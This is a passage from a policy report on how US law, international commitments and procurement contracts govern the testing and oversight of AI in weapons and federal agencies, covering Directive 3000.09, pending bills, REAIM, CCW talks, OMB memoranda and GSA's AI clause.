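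The law covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". Here a moving reference makes oversight stronger, because the department cannot escape the reporting duty by renumbering the directive. But the duty only applies if the next version still has a review to waive. If an update abolished senior review or exempted most weapons from it, the department would have nothing to report under this law. It would still have to report the update itself under the 2024 act, so each duty covers a gap left by the other.

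A waiver from the Barrier Removal Board is a harder case. The board gets its power from Hegseth's January memorandum, so a lawyer might argue that its waivers are not "under" the directive and that Congress need not be told about them. Another lawyer could respond that Congress wanted to know whenever a weapon skipped the review, whichever official allowed it. Nothing public indicates that anyone has tested the question.

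Neither duty stops the department from changing or waiving the review, and it can notify the committees a month after the decision. In a war, a weapon could already be in use by then.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further by writing the existing review process into law, along with criteria for testing. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would add a section on autonomous weapons to the main body of military law. If the provisions passed, the Secretary could no longer abolish the review by amending the directive, because only Congress can remove a statutory requirement.

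The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check, since an inspector may not be able to tell whether an officer's judgment was "appropriate". A human operator would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or shut it down. The weapon would also need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

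The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss might be a drone that locked onto an ambulance before its operator stopped it. No court or newspaper is likely to hear of it because nobody was hurt, but with ten such records, testers would know where to look. The records would also begin to fill the gap in evidence about breaches that somebody prevented. Their usefulness would depend on who could read them and whether units reported their own mistakes.

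Alongside its restrictions, the draft statute endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Department of Defense to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would also require systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy", so some of its content would come from the department itself. This does no harm where the policy adds to the statute's own requirements, but where the statute leaves a point entirely to policy, the department could still loosen the requirement by changing the policy.

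Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, another bill from June 2026, instead cites documents as they stood on a fixed date. It would require AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy "as in effect on January 1, 2025". A later Secretary could revise either document, but weapons would still have to meet the old version. The bill qualifies this requirement with "but not limited to", which leaves room for stricter rules. The Secretary would have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect, so outsiders could compare the two versions before the change.

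The drawback is that a statute can also preserve bad rules, since changing it takes an act of Congress. The department wrote the 2023 directive before it had large language models on its classified networks, and tests designed for a missile's guidance software may miss the ways a chatbot fails. Congress might sensibly put the requirements for approvals, record-keeping and the ability to shut a weapon down into law, since these are unlikely to become outdated, and leave the test methods to a directive that officials can revise each year.

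The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and its provisions may not be in the final act. The full Senate has to pass a defence bill, negotiators have to reconcile it with the House's, and the president has to sign the result. The House Armed Services Committee also had sections on reporting AI incidents and updating the policy for autonomous systems, so the two chambers were working on the same subjects. If negotiators drop the Senate's text, the department can still rewrite the review on its own authority and tell Congress up to 30 days later.

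## What international commitments add to national rules

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, but not the agreements the United States has made with other countries. Some of those agreements are treaties, and others are political commitments, which are not legally binding. States must also follow customary international law, the rules that nearly all of them treat as binding, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. That ban applies to strikes planned with AI, although no treaty yet deals specifically with AI in weapons.

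### The duty to review new weapons

The most relevant treaty duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Legal reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The last question is the hardest for AI, because a drone that recognises tanks reliably on a test range might mistake tractors for tanks in a farming district. Reviewers therefore need the engineers' test results before they can answer it.

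More than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and China, have joined the Protocol. Each designs its own review and may keep the results secret, and only a small minority have told others that they have a standing procedure.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. American military lawyers have still reviewed new weapons since the 1970s, because the department's own policy requires it. Israel, also outside the Protocol, says it reviews weapons too. Abolishing the reviews would put Britain in breach of the Protocol, but an American Secretary could abolish them by amending a directive. The law of war would still forbid American forces to use an indiscriminate weapon, but nobody would have to check beforehand whether a weapon was indiscriminate. Congress has made such a change somewhat easier to notice. According to AGORA, the 2026 defence act added legal reviews to an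 earlier statute's provisions on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

It is less clear whether a program like Maven needs a review at all. A government could count software that proposes targets as a "means or method of warfare", or it could argue that the software harms nobody until a person acts on its advice. Two parties to the Protocol might therefore review different things under the same article.

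### The Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States first presented its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November. Three weeks later there were 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Growth then slowed, and the total reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 that November. Wang reported that Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among the early endorsers and China was not.

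The Declaration contains ten measures. For example, states should test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the text paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They stress that the Declaration creates no new legal obligations, and they read "military AI capabilities" broadly enough to cover payroll software and programs that help commanders make decisions.

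The endorsers held their first plenary in Washington in March 2024 and planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of the first three produced a document that states could endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, compares support for the three documents.

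| REAIM document | Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 within weeks, later 45 | No | No |

The later figure comes from the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which includes Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine.

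In the 2026 text, the most practical of the three, REAIM invites states to put testing requirements into procurement, conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and keep audit trails with a way to report incidents. REAIM also states that AI used to support decisions should not replace human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on matters such as the operator's training and fatigue. This bears directly on Maven, and an officer with hundreds of targets to approve in a day would be an obvious case to examine.

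RSIS points out that the text adopts only two of the five main recommendations from REAIM's expert commission. The three it leaves out are a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

The number of endorsements, which RSIS uses to gauge support for limits on military AI, is an imprecise measure. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, according to several people at the summit, tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. A government could agree with the whole text and still not sign it, to avoid annoying the United States.

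### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons runs mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), so the experts could write rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations (2026).

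In October, seven countries proposed that the next stage include 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, adopted neither proposal. The members agreed only that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported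 or were open to negotiating binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting, all 128 would agree only 28% of the time. Objections on this subject are much more likely than that, because the states with the most advanced weapons have the most to give up. The earliest a text could be finished is now 2028, and a binding one would apply only to the states that ratified it.

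Four of the seven countries that asked for treaty negotiations, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, had also endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, so making voluntary promises did not stop them from seeking a binding agreement. Such promises might still reduce interest in a treaty in Washington, where officials could offer voluntary norms as the alternative to binding ones. A supplier's code might similarly make a legislature less interested in a statute.

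### The Declaration beside American policy

Much of the Declaration came from rules that the Pentagon already had. The table compares three of its measures with their American counterparts.

| Subject | The Declaration | American policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended bias | States should take "proactive steps" to minimise it | The department "will take deliberate steps" to minimise it | Almost none |
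| Senior oversight | Senior officials should oversee all "high-consequence" military AI | Holders of four named posts approve most autonomous weapons | The Declaration covers more systems in less detail |
| Systems that change | States should ensure that safety features have not degraded, for example by monitoring | The department must test a weapon again after a change to its operating state | The Declaration covers more systems with a weaker check |

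Steene and Jenks write that the Declaration's measure on bias is based on one of the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. NATO has nearly the same sentence. The United States added no content by repeating its domestic rule, but dozens of governments can now complain about a breach. None of the three versions defines how much bias is acceptable, so a German official who checked an American system against the Declaration would have no firmer standard than the Pentagon's own staff.

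The Declaration's oversight measure adds to national rules because it is not limited to weapons. It also covers "high-consequence" software that only proposes targets, and a program that helps to select thousands of targets surely qualifies. However, American officials decide what "high-consequence" means in practice, and the Declaration does not require a review at any particular stage. If the department abolished its senior review, it could claim that routine management meetings satisfied the measure. Steene and Jenks would disagree, since they think the measure calls for more than general oversight of the defence establishment.

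The Pentagon could comply with the Declaration while testing less than its own directive requires. If a supplier retrained the model in a drone, the directive would require new tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the Declaration, the department could instead monitor the drone's performance in the field, where a fault might go unnoticed until it caused a casualty.

The Declaration does little to help outsiders see how a state oversees its weapons. It calls for systems that the state's own defence personnel can audit, but Steene and Jenks say that it is not meant to open those systems to outsiders. The promise to publish information has had little visible effect on the directive. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

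### How a promise can change conduct

An ally can make the other side more likely to keep a promise by tying it to something that side needs, such as an airbase. A week after the White House ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect allies and partners if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the department had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to undermine American basing and overflight rights, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). If a faulty drone killed villagers near a base, the host country's parliament might close the base despite any agreement its government had signed.

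Cluster munitions provide a precedent. After Britain joined the 2008 treaty banning them, the United States, which has not joined, removed its stocks from British territory. Britain could cite a legal duty under that treaty. It could also make the Declaration a condition for using a base, but the Declaration creates no such duty, and an American negotiator would know that Britain was free to drop the condition. No ally appears to have set such a condition for military AI.

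Domestic law can also make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it. Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad to sign an international code of conduct that began as a voluntary scheme. A defence ministry could similarly require every AI supplier to provide the audit trails in the 2026 REAIM text. The supplier would then have a contractual duty, even though its government had only a political one.

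The remaining route is reputation, because a government that breaks a public promise may find that others value its next one less. This depends on someone discovering the breach, and few people could do so on a classified network. Even if they knew, other governments might not object. The United States declined to endorse the REAIM document little more than two years after asking other governments to endorse its own, and outsiders can see no penalty.

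### What research on voluntary rules has found

No published study seems to have measured whether the Declaration or the REAIM documents changed what any military does. The best evidence on non-binding agreements comes from other fields, and some of the most careful work is on money laundering.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, recommends that governments make sure anyone who sets up a company can be traced. Its recommendations are not legally binding. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether this happens. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up an anonymous company. They varied the wording at random so that any difference in the replies would come from the wording and not from the kind of firm.

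The firms failed to ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the international standard made firms no more likely to follow it. Firms in tax havens followed it more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, even though the rich countries had done most to promote it. A plausible reason is that rich countries had spent years threatening tax havens with blacklists. The experiment does not prove this, because the threats were not randomly assigned. It also measured the conduct of firms, and that of states only indirectly.

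*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, compared countries that the FATF had publicly listed as poor performers with countries it had not listed. Listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF recommends. Banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier, so being listed costs the country money even without a treaty. However, the FATF listed countries with bad records, which had the most left to fix.

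Environmental promises show a more mixed result. In a 1987 declaration, governments around the North Sea agreed to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable waters by about half by 1995. Most roughly halved phosphorus, but nitrogen fell much less. Sewage works can remove phosphorus and manufacturers can take it out of detergents, whereas much of the nitrogen comes from farms. Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad, who studied such cases in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), argue that non-binding declarations helped governments agree on ambitious targets quickly, and that binding rules helped them meet those targets. Some of the reduction might have happened without the declaration, and there is no comparable case to check this against.

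In both fields, outsiders could tell who was falling behind, because the FATF sends assessors to its members and publishes what they find, and chemists can measure phosphorus in a river. The Declaration has no assessors, public ranking or numerical targets, so it will probably change behaviour less than the FATF's list did.

### One tool, two allies

Suppose American and British officers share a program that proposes targets. It runs on an American network, and some of the American aircraft fly from a base in Britain. Both countries have endorsed the Political Declaration. Only Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and endorsed the 2026 REAIM document.

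Each government answers for what its own forces do with the program, so which country's rules apply depends on who is acting.

| Step | Rules that govern it | What the other ally can do |
|---|---|---|
| British forces adopt the program | British, including Article 36 if the program is a means or method of warfare | Supply or withhold American test results |
| An American analyst uses it to propose a target | American | Ask how the program ranks targets |
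| A British officer approves a strike by a British aircraft | British | Offer further intelligence, but not order the strike |
| An American officer approves a strike by an American aircraft based in Britain | American, within Britain's terms for the base | Refuse the use of the base |

At the first step, Britain cannot adopt the American legal review as its own, because Article 36 requires it to reach its own conclusion. It may use American test results as evidence, but if it runs no tests itself, its lawyers will probably also miss a fault that the American testers missed.

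At the third step, the British officer should exercise her own judgement, as the REAIM document recommends. She might look at the original images, find that the supposed barracks has an ambulance outside, and refuse. Coalitions often give each country an officer, the "red card holder", who can keep that country's aircraft out of a strike. But the American commander might then give the target to an American crew. Britain's stricter commitment would have governed Britain's conduct without preventing the strike, just as Anthropic's terms stopped applying to Maven once the Pentagon had changed suppliers.

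The base gives Britain more influence, provided the American aircraft have nowhere else within range. Britain also has a legal reason to use that influence. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can itself be responsible if the act would also be unlawful for the helping state. A deliberate attack on a clinic would meet that test, but an American officer's hasty approval of a lawful target would not, because it would fail to meet only a political commitment that the United States never made. Britain could still demand slower approvals as a condition of using the base, but it would have to negotiate for them because it would have no right to them.

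Allies can interpret even a shared promise differently. Tan describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear from the Pentagon's definitions whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. American planners might say that the commander had already chosen those tanks, while British planners might insist on a new human decision. The allies would do better to settle this in writing before the operation, along with who must retest the shared program if its supplier updates it partway through.

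## How legal duties reach suppliers through procurement contracts

Two allies that share an AI program can agree on who retests it after an update, but their agreement does not bind the company that writes the update. US rules on testing AI in civilian agencies likewise bind only officials, who have to write the supplier's testing duties into a contract.

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a tool that recommends which claims to approve. An integrator built the tool on another company's language model. The agency has a duty to test the tool before using it, but only the model's developer knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed.

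### From Congress to the model developer

The testing duty passes through several documents before it reaches the developer.

| Step | What it contains on testing | Who checks | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | An order to the White House budget office to write guidance on AI | Congress, with help from its audit office, GAO | The duty itself, if the budget office rewrites the guidance |
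| Memorandum on using AI | A duty to test "high-impact" AI before deployment | The budget office | Pilots, waived cases and uses that an agency classes as lower-impact |
| Agency's plan | How the agency will comply | The budget office, and anyone who reads the published plan | Detail, and consistency between agencies |
| Agency's contract | Time and access for tests | The agency's contracting and technical staff | Terms that an older or ready-made contract lacks |
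| Integrator's contract with the developer | Whatever the integrator has to pass on or manages to negotiate | The integrator | Access to the model, and warning of changes |
| Developer's own records | The tests it ran and their results | The developer, unless a contract lets others in | Knowledge of the model's faults |

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance on how agencies use AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to make AI contracts follow that guidance. Because the testing duty is in the guidance, OMB can change it without a vote in Congress, and it replaced its first memorandum on AI use after about a year.

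The current memorandum is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services, and it presumes that tools for deciding on federal benefits qualify. Tests must reflect what the agency expects to happen in real use. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review an assessment of its likely effects, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the programme's results, but that official may also be the person most eager to start using the tool.

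An agency that cannot see a model's code or training data can still test the model by studying its answers to questions. The benefits agency could give the model 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes the agency already knows. The memorandum also lets the agency send its test cases to the vendor and get the results back, but the agency then relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the duty if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact tools met the rules, and they must stop using any that do not. There appears to be no public count of how many tools agencies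 had tested or stopped using by then.

M-25-21 governs only agencies and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The memorandum therefore gives no right to sue to someone wrongly denied a benefit by the tool, and it places no duty on the tool's supplier.

Each agency must publish a plan for complying with M-25-21, and a new one every two years until 2036. The Federation of American Scientists considers consistent implementation harder under this memo than under its predecessor because the memo leaves more to each agency. For example, two agencies could buy the same claims tool, one could test it on 5,000 old claims and the other on 50, and both could report that they had tested it.

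A second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to evaluate a system independently, using test data the vendor cannot see. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead if it closely oversees them and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version.

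M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies advertised on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems.

A legal duty can be lost at each of the five handovers between the statute and the developer. As an invented example, if each handover independently preserved the duty in 90% of purchases, the duty would reach the developer in only 59% of purchases (0.9⁵). Although an extra independent check helps, an extra handover makes the duty less likely to reach the developer.

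### How a purchase can miss the developer

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The benefits agency's contract with the integrator might give the agency 30 days to test each new version of the claims tool, while the developer's standard terms with the integrator allow the developer to replace the model overnight. If the developer does so, the agency can claim against the integrator or end their contract, but it has no agreement with the developer to enforce.

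A flow-down clause is a contract term that a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Here it would require the integrator to get the same 30 days from the developer. The integrator would normally still have to enforce the promise, and a small integrator may have little influence over a developer with thousands of other customers.

Standard commercial terms cause a related problem because the supplier wrote them for all its customers. Federal purchasing rules now generally require agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and vendors sometimes add AI that the agency didn't request. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes an agency that bought software to track building maintenance, for which the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. The agency had set no requirements for a chatbot, so it had nothing to test it against.

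M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. OMB says word processing software that people use mainly for its AI would probably be covered. A series of updates could therefore bring a product under the memo while the agency's contract stays the same.

Agencies can also order from a catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. The catalogue lists approved vendors with prices already agreed. Ordering from it is quicker than writing a new contract, but the ordering agency, which knows how it will use the tool, did not write the main terms.

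The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft plans for protecting communities from natural disasters. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the vendor to test the planning features after the award. FEMA could still examine the tool's drafts, but it lacked time with the vendor's experts and would have needed the vendor's voluntary cooperation for any test that required access to the model's inner workings.

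### What auditors have found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 government-wide AI requirements in effect as of July 2025, after reviewing five statutes, six presidential orders and three OMB memoranda. It also found ten oversight and advisory groups that help carry them out. The 94 include duties to list AI uses, appoint a chief AI officer and support research institutes, so the total is a poor measure of how many apply to any one tool. GAO did not test whether agencies met the requirements.

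GAO's earlier audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tested compliance and found that agencies had not met all the requirements then in force. Some of their lists of AI uses were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and followed them up in its 2025 report. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations, and the other 16 had carried out none. Some of the rules had changed by then, so an open recommendation does not prove that an agency was still breaking a rule.

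The 2023 audit also found that agencies could not write their required plans for following OMB's guidance on AI because OMB had not yet issued it. Meanwhile, the number of AI uses to check was growing. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that the uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

For its 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. M-25-22 had required GSA to build a website where agencies could share information such as contract language, but officials said they were not prepared to contribute because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons. Another agency could therefore repeat FEMA's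 mistake without knowing FEMA had made it. OMB's deadline for updating those policies was 29 December 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

The 13 purchases GAO selected show how an agency can lose the power to demand tests. GAO did not select them at random, so they cannot show how often testing terms are missing. The contracts also date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22, so they cannot show whether the new memorandum has solved the problem.

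### GSA's standard clause

GSA has tried to put many of the missing terms into one clause for purchases of large language models. Its first draft, from March 2026, required suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful government purpose, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. This was close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement. GSA pulled back from the licence requirement in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

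Under the June draft, duties would still flow down to developers and others who might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the draft. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

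The final clause largely adopts Nvidia's principle. GSA issued it in late September as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. The deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent regulation (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of vendors on 6 November (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Formal rulemaking had not followed by late November.

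According to Will and Wiley, the main contractor must:

- tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model materially more biased, less accurate or less restrained by safety measures
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours
- use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and keep records of having done so
- pass the clause on to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data.

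The contract terms allow the government to suspend use of the model at any time. They also allow it to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, but agency staff still have to do the testing.

If the benefits agency decides 2,000 claims a day, it could put 14,000 through a worse model in the seven days before the notice arrives. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers, reads the clause as combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. An agency that got this access early enough could test the new model before switching.

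Under the narrower flow-down, the clause counts a company as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that delivers a copy of its model to an integrator and never receives an agency's prompts may fall outside that definition. Excluding the developer makes sense for data protection, because it holds no government data, but for testing it may leave out the company that knows most about the model's faults. The integrator would have seven days to report a harmful change, but it might learn of the change only if the developer chose to disclose it.

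The clause overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, including "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button. If a supplier's standard terms let it wait a month before announcing changes, the seven-day rule would apply instead. A usage policy that prohibits mass surveillance would probably still apply, because GSA dropped the licence for every lawful purpose, which would have conflicted with such a ban. GSA therefore leaves suppliers more room to set limits than the Pentagon does, although an agency that objected to a limit could still suspend the model and buy another.

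Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December, so there is no record yet of an agency using it to obtain a test or stop a harmful change.

### Seeing only the next link

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that contracts like these are hard to police because each organisation in the chain can see what its immediate neighbours do but little beyond them. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". The organisations are connected by flows of data and jointly produce what an AI system does.

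Suppose an update makes the language model misread hyphenated surnames, and the claims tool starts rejecting people who have them. The agency sees more rejections but does not know the model has changed, and the developer does not know that anyone uses the model to decide claims. The integrator could link the rejections to the update, but only if it checked. Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" concerned officials in one government, whom a single inquiry could question. Here an inquiry would have to question separate companies, which may have trade secrets to protect and may be in different countries.

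However, a buyer does not need to see the whole supply chain if one party is responsible for all of it. GSA's clause holds the main contractor responsible for compliance, even when a subcontractor is at fault. An integrator that has to pay for a developer's mistakes has good reason to question the developer before signing. An agency can also catch the surname error without knowing anything about the model if its old test claims include some hyphenated names and it reruns the test after every update. Both remedies still depend on someone noticing a failure.

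### Face recognition at the border

In 2018 US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, tested cameras that photographed people in cars at a Texas border crossing for face recognition. Federal privacy law, the department's security rules and the contract all restricted what the companies involved could do with the images. A subcontractor, Perceptics, copied about 184,000 images of travellers to its own network without the agency's permission or knowledge. In 2019 hackers broke into that network, and at least 19 of the images appeared on the dark web.

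The department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2020 and found that Perceptics' staff had broken the department's security and privacy rules. The agency could not see what its subcontractor was doing, much as Cobbe and her colleagues would expect. But a better flow-down clause would probably have changed little, because the restrictions already applied to Perceptics and the failure was in checking that it complied. The inspector general also found that the agency's own security practices were too weak to prevent the copying. The agency had left the images on an unencrypted device, and it could have improved its practices without seeing the rest of the supply chain.

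Testing face recognition is harder to arrange through a contract than protecting data, because the right test depends on how an office uses the software. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security bought a fixed-price licence for face-matching software to use across the department, including to help verify travellers' identities at airports. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to search for a face among many in a public place, or for biometric identification in law enforcement. It does not name the comparison of one traveller with one passport photo, though that use might still meet its general definition. Separately, a 2023 department directive required tests of face recognition for unintended bias. GSA's new clause would not apply, since it covers only large language models.

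Suppose the software wrongly declares a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons (an invented rate). A traveller with somebody else's passport would have a 0.01% chance of getting through. If an officer instead compares a stranger's face with 5,000 photos of suspects, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. The department could therefore learn little about the search for suspects from a good result at the airport gate. A vendor that sold one licence for the whole department may not know whether an office is checking passports or searching for suspects.

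## Uses that fall between the regimes

GSA's new clause covers only large language models, so it leaves out face-matching software. A use can go unsupervised in this way without anyone breaking a rule, because every rule has a limited scope and a use may fall outside all of them.

A table with the system's uses down the side and the regimes across the top can help to find gaps before they cause harm. A cell is "covered" if the regime limits the use or requires someone to check it, "excluded" if the use is outside the regime's scope, and "unclear" if competent lawyers could disagree. A row without a covered cell is a possible gap. If a row has only one, oversight of that use depends on whoever can change that regime. It helps to have two people fill in the table separately, since any cell on which they differ is probably unclear.

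The table below does this for a language model on the Pentagon's classified network, using the contract terms that OpenAI has published.

| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Budget office memoranda | EU AI Act | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered for private information about Americans |
| Proposing targets | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
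| Analysing purchased data about citizens | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered if the surveillance is intentional |
| Directing a weapon | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |

Proposing targets is the only use in the table that no regime covers. OpenAI's terms prohibit the model from taking over decisions that need a human's approval, but an officer who approves each target still formally makes the decision. Coverage of directing a weapon depends on a directive that the department can amend by itself. Coverage of purchased data depends on one supplier's contract, so the same search might fall under no regime if an analyst ran it on another company's model.

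The table omits the Political Declaration. The Declaration probably covers software that proposes targets, but it gives nobody the power to check that software. The table also omits laws that do not mention AI, such as the law of war.

### Exclusions on both sides

Most of the exclusions are deliberate. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act would not normally cover an American military network anyway, but the exclusion also applies if a European force uses a foreign system's output for those purposes.

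The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, give the legislators' reasons. In the text published by the Council of the EU, they say that national security is the sole responsibility of member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in war. But the treaty duty to review new weapons may not cover software that only gives advice. The Act therefore leaves this software to international law, which governs the strike but may not require anyone to test the software.

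The American exclusions combine in a similar way. The budget office's memoranda exclude national security systems, presumably because defence and intelligence agencies have their own rules. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on autonomy apply only to weapons. A program that proposes targets can therefore fall outside both sets of rules, because it is military but not a weapon. Each exclusion makes sense on its own, but neither the budget office nor the Pentagon has to check that the other's rules cover what it excludes.

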